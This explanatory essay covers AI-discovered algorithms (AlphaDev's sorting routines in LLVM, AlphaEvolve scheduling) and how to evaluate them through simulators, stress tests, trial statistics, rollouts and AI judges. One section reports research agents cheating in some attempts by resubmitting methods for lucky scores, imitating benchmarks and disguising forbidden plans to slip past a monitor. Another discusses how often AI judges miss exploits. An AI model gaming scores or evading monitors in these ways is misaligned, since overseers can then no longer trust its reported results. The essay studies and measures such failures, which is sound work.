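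Marco Gelmi (2022) of Google DeepMind submitted the routines in January 2022 as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. A branch is a point where a program takes one of two paths. Processors predict which path the program will take, and a wrong prediction slows the program. The new routines avoid branches by selecting between values.

Nikolas Klauser, one of the reviewers, asked whether they would also help with numbers that may be missing. Gelmi tried it and found no gain on an Intel processor. On an ARM processor, lists of 3 to 16 items took 2% to 14% longer, so he left this type out. Another reviewer noticed that the code made needless copies of the comparison function. An existing test should have caught this but did not cover the new code, so Gelmi extended it.

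Louis Dionne, who had the final say, raised the most important objection, which was that the new routine could be slower when programmers supply their own comparison function. For three items in random order, the old routine makes 2.67 comparisons on average, and the new one always makes three. With plain numbers, the extra comparisons take less time than the wrong guesses they avoid. But if each comparison takes 1,000 nanoseconds, for instance because it looks up two customers' records, the new routine takes about 330 nanoseconds longer for every three items. Gelmi therefore limited the routines to plain numbers and standard comparisons such as "less than".

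Dionne also suspected that LLVM's sorting tests were inadequate. Gelmi found that they checked only whether the output was in order, and added a check that it contains the same items as the input.

Dionne approved the patch on 6 April, calling it a "no-brainer" now that its scope was narrower. LLVM recorded significant speed-ups on random whole numbers with Intel, AMD and ARM processors. The reviewers discussed the code as they would any other contributor's and hardly needed to know how AlphaDev had found it.

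Others later compared AlphaDev's routines with alternatives. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), Cassio Neri wrote a straightforward routine for sorting three items, which seemed faster than AlphaDev's. With overhead subtracted, AlphaDev's took about 6% longer, even though it had 17 instructions and his had 18. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) built AlphaDev's routines into larger sorting programs. The routines for six to eight items made merge sort consistently faster, but most versions that accept lists of varying length brought no significant improvement.

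### How simulators mislead

Most searches have to use a simulator. Cheng and colleagues explain that a real system's code is often too long for a language model's prompt, and that a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. They add that it is hard to build a simulator that is both inexpensive and faithful to the real system.

A benchmark can misrepresent how code will perform in use, even when it runs the real code on a real processor. In LLVM's benchmarks, AlphaDev's routine for sorting four items looked poor on lists in a fixed order. Gelmi explained that the benchmark sorted the same order repeatedly, so the processor came to predict every branch of the old routine correctly, which would rarely happen in practice.

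A change to LLVM's sorting function, unrelated to AlphaDev, looked better in benchmarks than in use. In *Modify std::sort*, Nilay Vaish (2022) reported gains of up to 50% from splitting lists without branches. Danila Kutenin (2024), who worked on the new sorting function at Google, says the improvement across Google's machines was 10–15%. He explains that a small benchmark keeps its data in the processor's fastest memory, whereas a real program often has to fetch data from slower memory.

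For schedulers, a small error in the simulator can become a large one when machines are busy. In a standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and job lengths, the average time a job spends waiting and running is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where λ is the number of jobs that arrive per second and μ is the number the machine can process. If μ is 100 and λ is 90, T is 0.1 seconds. If the real machine manages only 95 jobs per second, T is 0.2 seconds, so a 5% error in the simulator has doubled the delay. With 50 arrivals per second, the same error would add only 11%.

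Replaying past jobs also leaves out how people and programs react to the new scheduler, because the recording contains the same jobs whatever the scheduler does. In real use, software often resubmits jobs that fail, and people may give a system more work when it gets faster.

People can test a simulator before trusting it by replaying last month with the old scheduler and comparing the result with what happened. A harder test is to simulate an earlier change to the scheduler and see whether the predicted effect matches the measured one. A simulator with an error of 2% can still show a gain of 0.7% if the error affects both schedulers equally, but somebody has to check that it does.

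### Stress tests for a scheduler

Ordinary test data contain few emergencies, so people have to create test cases for them. These should be cases that the search did not use to score candidates. The Gemini probe team followed the same principle when it tried to hold out whole kinds of prompt. AlphaEvolve's published scheduling rule is simple enough that people can work out some of the tests by reading it.

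A discovered scheduler should be tested under overload. Suppose a cluster of machines can finish 100 jobs a minute, and testers send it 150 a minute for an hour, then 80 a minute. The backlog reaches 3,000 jobs, then should shrink by 20 a minute and clear in 150 minutes. If it takes much longer, the scheduler is wasting capacity, perhaps by starting jobs and then cancelling them. People also have to decide in advance which jobs should wait.

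A machine-failure test switches off single machines, then a whole group that shares a power supply, and later brings them back. A faulty machine that crashes every job immediately is a particularly useful case because AlphaEvolve's rule might keep sending jobs to it. The machine always looks empty, and the rule favours machines with plenty of room. Borg combines the rule's score with other objectives, which may prevent this, but the test should confirm that it does.

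A new scheduler should be tested on unusual mixes of jobs. If 5% of normal jobs need a lot of memory and little processing, testers can raise that share to 50% and compare the new scheduler with the old one on the same jobs. Novikov and colleagues describe their rule as tailored to Google's workloads, so anyone who copies it from the white paper needs this test even more than Google did.

**Hostile inputs** include malformed requests, requests for far more than a job needs, and thousands of tiny jobs from one user. A job that requests no processor capacity would make AlphaEvolve's published rule divide by zero. Someone can see this by reading the formula, which is a practical advantage of readable code. Borg may already reject such jobs, and people have to decide whether the scheduler should rely on that.

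Inputs can cause harm even when nobody intends it. The branch-free splitting that Vaish added to LLVM assumes that the comparison function is consistent, as the C++ standard requires. Some users' functions broke this rule, for instance by ranking a before b and also b before a, which could make the new code read memory outside the list. Dionne therefore removed the new code from LLVM 16 in *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (2023). He had also added checks that catch the problem, but estimated that 99.9% of users had such checks switched off, as LLVM's change log records.

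### How many clean trials are enough?

If a program's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a program has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a scheduler fails at most once in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 47,000 trials. If people repair the program after a failure, they have to restart the count because the program has changed.

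A person also has to decide whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough. At that rate, a scheduler that makes a million decisions a day could fail 100 times a day. A formal proof can rule out some kinds of failure without any trials, but only those that the specification covers.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but decisions made on the same afternoon usually aren't. Suppose a scheduler fails only on days when a large customer closes its accounts, about one day in 100. A test of 30,000 trials over three days has a 97% chance of missing every such day. For this fault, each day counts as one trial, so the test would have to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

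The rule also assumes that future conditions resemble those of the test. The overall failure rate is an average over kinds of job,

$$p = \sum_k q_k\,p_k,$$

where qₖ is the share of jobs of kind k and pₖ is the failure rate for that kind. Suppose a scheduler fails on 10% of jobs that need unusually large amounts of memory, and never on others. If one job in 10,000 is of this kind, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, and the scheduler has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 trials. Then the company launches a product that raises the share to 20%, and the scheduler fails on one job in 50. The upper limit of 1 in 10,000 was correct for the old mix of jobs and is useless for the new one.

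Thirty trials using only these jobs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the fault, which is the main reason to run stress tests as well as collecting clean trials. Average performance hardly matters against an attacker, who can find one input that fails and send it every time.

### Rollout, monitoring and a way back

When people roll out a scheduler in stages, they should switch whole clusters, chosen at random, because two schedulers that share machines would affect each other's results.

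Early stages are better at detecting harm than at confirming a small gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² clusters, where σ is the standard deviation between clusters. If σ is 2 percentage points, detecting a gain of 0.7 points takes about 131 clusters in each group. A test with ten in each could reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more. An early stage that shows no clear difference is therefore consistent with a small gain or a small loss, and isn't a reason to abandon a good scheduler.

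Monitoring has to continue after the rollout, because other people keep changing the system. In August 2024, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) reorganised the code around AlphaDev's routines. Dionne approved the patch as a tidy-up that did not meaningfully change the code's function. Within three weeks, Christopher Di Bella reported that collections of up to about 300 items took roughly 20% longer to sort. Alexander Kornienko put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the machine. Lists of over 5,000 items were sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast as before, but he said this did not matter to his team, whose production code sorts smaller lists.

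They then had to choose between reverting to the old version and repairing the new one. Klauser preferred a repair, since the results were still correct. A user named eaeltsin wrote that the uncertainty was blocking internal releases, and Dionne suggested undoing the patch and splitting it up to find the cause. He reverted it on 20 September.

A month later Kutenin explained that the patch had been correct, because it fixed a problem dating from 1 February 2023. Sorting large lists had been too slow for almost 19 months, and he says his team missed it by accident. Klauser restored the patch on 30 October because he judged it desirable overall, despite the slowdown on small inputs. Someone who mostly sorts small lists could reasonably have decided the opposite. AlphaDev's routines stayed in place through both reversals, and LLVM's source code still contained the one for sorting five items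 in August 2026.

Undoing a change to software can take minutes if people have kept the old version and practised switching back. They should agree beforehand on what would trigger the switch, such as a 2% rise in failed jobs, because people who have spent months on a new scheduler may want to wait for more data. Google can restore an old scheduling rule, but it can't change a circuit once it has manufactured the chip. The chip's designers therefore had to be sure of the circuit before production, since they couldn't learn from a small rollout first.

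## Can AI models take over the judging?

A search can write and test programs all night, but somebody still has to choose what to search for and decide whether to believe the result. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 PhD students, who spent 41.6% of their research time on designing and evaluating algorithms. If software makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

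$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

With f = 0.416, doing design and evaluation ten times as fast makes the project 1.6 times as fast. Removing them would make it only 1/(1 − 0.416), or about 1.7, times as fast. A larger speedup requires automating some of the other 58.4%, such as choosing problems and interpreting results. The formula assumes one project at a time. A student who starts a second project while the first search runs could gain more, but would have twice as many results to judge.

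### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI reviewers such as Vesper's already look for exploits while a search runs. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, went further and let AI agents choose which ideas to pursue. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that correct faults in language models.

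The study covered ten faults in the models being trained, one at a time. Five were agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying harmful requests in disguise, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, and stating things the model had reason to "know" were false. The other five were making claims that a source doesn't support, showing social bias, revealing private information, exploiting a proxy for the user's goal, and hiding uncertainty. All the models were small and publicly available.

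Before each search, four agents wrote a survey of published methods. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, each agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few methods and picked one. It had to describe the method in a short paper before training began, so it couldn't make up a reason for a lucky result afterwards. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper. Each approved method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model.

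Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents couldn't win by ignoring a difficult benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. A method that closed half the gap on all three would score 50%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

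The results carried over well to tests outside the search. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested those they chose on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the improvements persisted. In almost every audit where another model tried to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better than the untrained ones. The results of searches scored on a single benchmark did not generalise in this way.

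Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The contest favoured the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so selection alone could have inflated it by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The geometric mean also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because neglecting one benchmark reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but they point out that an agent costs about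 $4 an hour in model use, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the computing for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

A second experiment gives better evidence about whether the agents need human direction. Thirty runs began with an idea from one of the researchers, and in another thirty the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. Experts seemed to benefit more from AlphaEvolve than other users, but in this experiment the agents could read the same literature as an expert, and they already had a well-designed score.

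People designed that score. They chose the ten faults, tested the benchmarks, decided which abilities a method must not damage, and kept one benchmark hidden. They also set the rules about data and the budget. The agents took over proposing methods and choosing which to try, but people still decided what counted as success. Chen and colleagues list undiscovered faults as the first weakness of the approach, because a search can't work on a fault that has no score.

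After the runs, a monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognise it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised.

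The researchers also tried the approach on a much larger model, with Claude Sonnet 5 producing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this raised the early version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The audits had been an independent test for the small models, but they weren't here, because the search used them as its score.

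### Can a model recognise a good idea?

The agents in that study could test an idea within an hour. In much research a test takes weeks, so people have to filter ideas before trying them. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this filtering for AI research.

LigBench first rewrites every idea as a summary with the same four parts: the aim, the main advance, the methods and the planned experiments. This keeps a judge from preferring an idea just because its description is longer. A model then compares the idea with similar papers whose peer-review scores are known. The scores work like chess ratings. A form of the Bradley–Terry formula turns the current scores of idea A and the paper it is compared with into E_A, the expected result for A. After the comparison, A's score changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K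 sets the size of the step. If A's expected result is 0.9, its score rises by 0.1K if it wins and falls by 0.9K if it loses.

On 100 pairs of ideas, the model agreed with PhD-level AI researchers 71% of the time about overall quality, 79% about contribution and 73% about soundness. Guessing would give 50%. With a sample this small, each figure could be off by about nine percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also compared models with peer-review scores on 269 pairs of papers:

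| Model | Overall quality | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on reviewed papers | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 62% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 70% | 83% |

The choice of judge matters, and a small model can learn much of the skill. GPT-5 made most of its mistakes on pairs that reviewers had scored almost equally, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. However, the reviews are public, so a model may have seen some of them during training, which would make it look like a better judge than it is.

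Even a fairly accurate judge loses many good ideas when it has to choose repeatedly. Suppose eight ideas compete in a knockout tournament, and the judge picks the better idea in each pair 75% of the time. The best idea must win three rounds, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.75³, or about 42%. That is much better than the 12.5% from a random draw, but the judge still discards the best idea more often than not. Putting the top three or four ideas through a real test would be safer than testing only the winner.

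An agreement rate of 71% is hard to judge without knowing how often experts agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a related task, in which 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI compared research reports written by an AI system. Five people judged each of ten pairs of reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, while the AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

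A simple model shows how good 68% might be. Suppose every pair has a better report, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.58,$$

which gives p = 0.7. A perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time. A judge that is right with probability q agrees with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), and setting this to 0.68 gives q = 0.95. The same assumptions predict that the judge would match the majority of five experts on 80% of pairs, and it did so on eight of ten.

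The AI judge may therefore be better than a typical expert at predicting what experts prefer as a group. But there were only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. In this model, that range is consistent with a judge that is right anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. The experts could also share a preference for something superficial, such as confident writing, and the judge could have learned it from texts by people like them.

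### Is a different choice a worse one?

Choosing between finished ideas is easier than deciding how to test one. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) compared an AI agent's research decisions with the human decisions in 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers gave the agent the idea and asked it to plan the experiments. They turned the human plan into a checklist and scored each item 1 if the agent's plan contained it, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 if it was missing.

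The mean score was 0.36 for the whole plan and 0.33 for the evaluation protocol, which covers metrics, test data, repeated runs and how to report uncertainty. A plan with one full match, two partial matches and three missing items would score 0.33. The agent did better at stating what the experiments should establish (0.52) than at working out how to establish it. In separate tasks, its best idea per paper scored 0.29, and the paper it wrote from finished results scored 0.65.

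These scores measure similarity, and two careful researchers may well test the same idea in different ways. The most useful comparison would be with a second human team that planned the same experiments without seeing the original. If that team also scored 0.35, the agent's score would reflect how much freedom researchers have more than it reflected the agent's judgement. The main tests also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Si and colleagues needed one whose training had ended before the papers came out.

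They did find what looks like a real weakness, which is that the agent tended to choose common models and standard metrics and rarely designed a measure for the question at hand. Standard metrics make results easier to compare, but they can miss the requirement that matters most, as the balance score did when one of the Berkeley load balancers neglected nearly all the experts. The agent's ideas differed most from people's when the original paper was about a new benchmark or evaluation method, with a score of 0.18, compared with 0.49 for papers that analyse existing systems.

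Artiles and colleagues looked for ideas that researchers would be unlikely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring components. One model learned which components tend to appear together in papers, and another learned which combinations researchers are likely to think of. The system picked sets of three components that seemed plausible but unlikely to occur to researchers, and Claude turned each set into a short proposal.

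Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each scored one proposal from each of four sources. The deliberately unusual ideas and those based on Claude's own choices tied at 4.03 for overall quality. Random combinations scored 3.75 and Gemini's choices 3.68. The raters didn't score unusual ideas lower, but with only ten proposals per source the differences are too small to rank the sources. Random combinations still scored well, which suggests that Claude could make a decent proposal out of almost anything, or that the raters couldn't tell a good idea from a well-written one. Tiptree, which sells research tools, funded the study, and two of the researchers are its founders.

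They also tested the system against later publications instead of opinions. Using only papers from before 2025, it ranked 1.14 million combinations by plausibility. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers in 2025, while a random selection would have included about 21. This is an impressive forecast of what researchers would publish, but it doesn't show that the ideas were good.

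Somebody has to judge the finished research to assess its quality. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and people who have already answered a question may favour their own approach. But they also know better than most what a convincing answer requires. Since the agents could do the engineering, they probably failed at deciding what work was worth doing or what it proved.

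### Evaluators that a model writes and measurements correct

When real tests take too long, people often replace the evaluator with a quick substitute. A physical test of a battery-charging method takes about four days to give an early result, and simulating traffic control in a large computer network can take 11 to 27 hours. *Janus*, published in August 2026, describes a system that lets a language model write the substitutes but doesn't use them to choose the winning program.

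The Janus researchers use a protein example to show why a fixed substitute isn't enough. They trained a model to predict the brightness of a fluorescent protein from measurements of variants close to the natural one. A search guided by these predictions moved towards variants less and less like those in the model's training data. The predicted brightness rose to about 5.6, while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

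In Janus, each substitute evaluator is a program in which a language model can include equations and thresholds it has learned from the scientific literature. The numbers in them are then fitted to real results. In one experiment, the evaluators had to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts losing it, with only 12 simulations to learn from. The language model's evaluator was off by half a step on average, where a step is the gap between one tested number of senders and the next. The best of five standard statistical methods was off by 2.1 steps.

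Janus keeps the evaluators that are best at picking out the top programs, even if their scores are otherwise inaccurate. An evaluator that rates every program ten points too high does no harm, because the order stays the same. Each evaluator also earns credit separately for different groups of similar programs. Its credit in a group is

$$(1-\alpha)F + \alpha g, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\kappa},$$

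where F measures how well it ranks programs with known results, g measures how well its recent recommendations turned out, n is the number of those recommendations with real results, and κ controls how fast the recent record takes over. If κ is 4, the two count equally after four real results, and the recent record counts for three quarters after twelve. An evaluator that the search has learned to fool therefore loses influence where it was fooled.

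The main safeguard is that the substitutes only choose which candidates get a real evaluation. A candidate can't become a parent or win the search until the real evaluator has approved it. Janus also regularly sends some candidates to the real evaluator without ranking them, in case all the substitutes undervalue the same kind of program.

The researchers compared Janus with a similar search that had no substitute evaluators. They counted how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the final improvement achieved by the search without substitutes. Janus needed 32 instead of 82 for battery charging, but the saving was smaller for designing an optical device, where it needed 40 instead of 48. Across five tasks, it needed 59.1% fewer on average. Each figure is based on three runs. When the researchers kept Janus from improving its substitute evaluators during the search, the final improvement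 shrank by 13% on one task and 34% on another.

In these experiments the "real" evaluator was a simulation, so Janus couldn't correct for anything the simulator left out. People still have to decide whether the simulator is good enough, or pay for physical tests.

### Reading the winning programs

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated almost everything in a search and then checked the results by hand. Their system improves reinforcement-learning algorithms for tasks such as making a simulated robot walk. Training one candidate fully takes 4 to 10 hours of processor time, so they used an evaluation cascade. In a search on the walking tasks they measured, they gave 230 candidates a short training run, about 18 of them a longer one, and five the full one. This took 87 hours instead of an estimated 1,330.

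The winning program beat the starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The researchers say they read every winner to check for reward hacking, violations of the test rules, and changes to settings that the search wasn't supposed to touch. Including nine further searches that began with stronger programs, there were 35 winners out of roughly 8,000 candidates, so reading them all was manageable. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the criteria and outcomes, but the appendix instead discusses the techniques that the search discovered, so readers can't tell how strict the checks were.

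On a task with a four-legged robot, the search improved the starting program by only 1.4%, and the score didn't show whether there was little left to gain or the search had explored too little. Li and colleagues read the winning program and saw that three of its five parts hadn't changed. It was also the only winner on the main algorithm that still measured its errors in the usual way, by squaring them, while the others had switched to measures that large errors affect less. They concluded that the search hadn't explored enough, restarted it from a stronger program, and got an improvement of 27.3%. The results of individual training runs vary a lot on this task, but the diagnosis seems right.

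Some average and converted scores were also misleading. In a task where a robot arm has to pick up an object and place it, the average score rose by a factor of 141, but the three training runs behind it scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the new program learned the task in only one of them. In another task, a car has to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. The starting program failed every time and got the worst possible result, −200, which the team's formula converted to 0.908 on a scale where good results are near 1. A person or AI judge who saw only the converted score would have thought the task was nearly solved.

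An AI reviewer could probably have noticed all three problems if given the code and the individual results. A simple experiment would be to have one read the same 35 programs and compare its findings with the researchers', to see what each missed.

### Who checks the judge?

If a model judges the candidates, its judgements need checking too. A second model could check them, but then its own judgements would need checking, and so on. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10% of exploits will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones.

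The usual reply is that an endless chain of judges is unnecessary because people can test a judge on cases with known answers. They could plant 100 known exploits among legitimate programs, then count how many exploits the judge finds and how many legitimate programs it flags by mistake. If it finds 90 of the exploits, its detection rate is about 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

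Known error rates make a judge's totals more useful, even if individual verdicts stay uncertain. Suppose a judge catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs. Among 1,000 programs with 20 exploits, it flags 18 exploits and 49 honest programs, or 6.7% in all. Taken at face value, that would be more than three times the true rate of 2%. The true rate can be recovered as

$$\frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02.$$

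For a search, the two exploits that the judge missed are the more serious problem. If it misses each exploit independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Because an exploit can score far above any honest program, a missed one will probably win the search. A judge that is right most of the time may therefore be good enough to steer a search but not to approve its winner. Checking the winner with a stricter method takes little time, as there is only one.

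Calibration also covers only the kinds of cases people thought to include. The search keeps producing new kinds of program, as in the protein example, so a judge that was accurate at the start can become inaccurate later. People can reduce this problem by regularly adding recent candidates with known results to the test set, much as Janus does.

Exact checks or real measurements, where they exist, end the chain of judges. The chain is harder to end for questions such as whether an idea is worth pursuing, because the known answers are themselves opinions. LigBench tests its judge against peer reviewers and other experts, so a judge that copied their mistakes would get a high score.

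The same objection applies to people, and human-made tests can contain many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, with tests that decide whether a proposed repair works. It is called "verified" because software developers screened the problems and tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. An AI judge that rightly accepted one of these solutions would have appeared to make a mistake.

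The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that models often failed. Choosing problems this way is also a practical way to find human errors. When capable models keep failing the same test, people can check the test as well as the answers, and here they had to examine 138 problems instead of 500.
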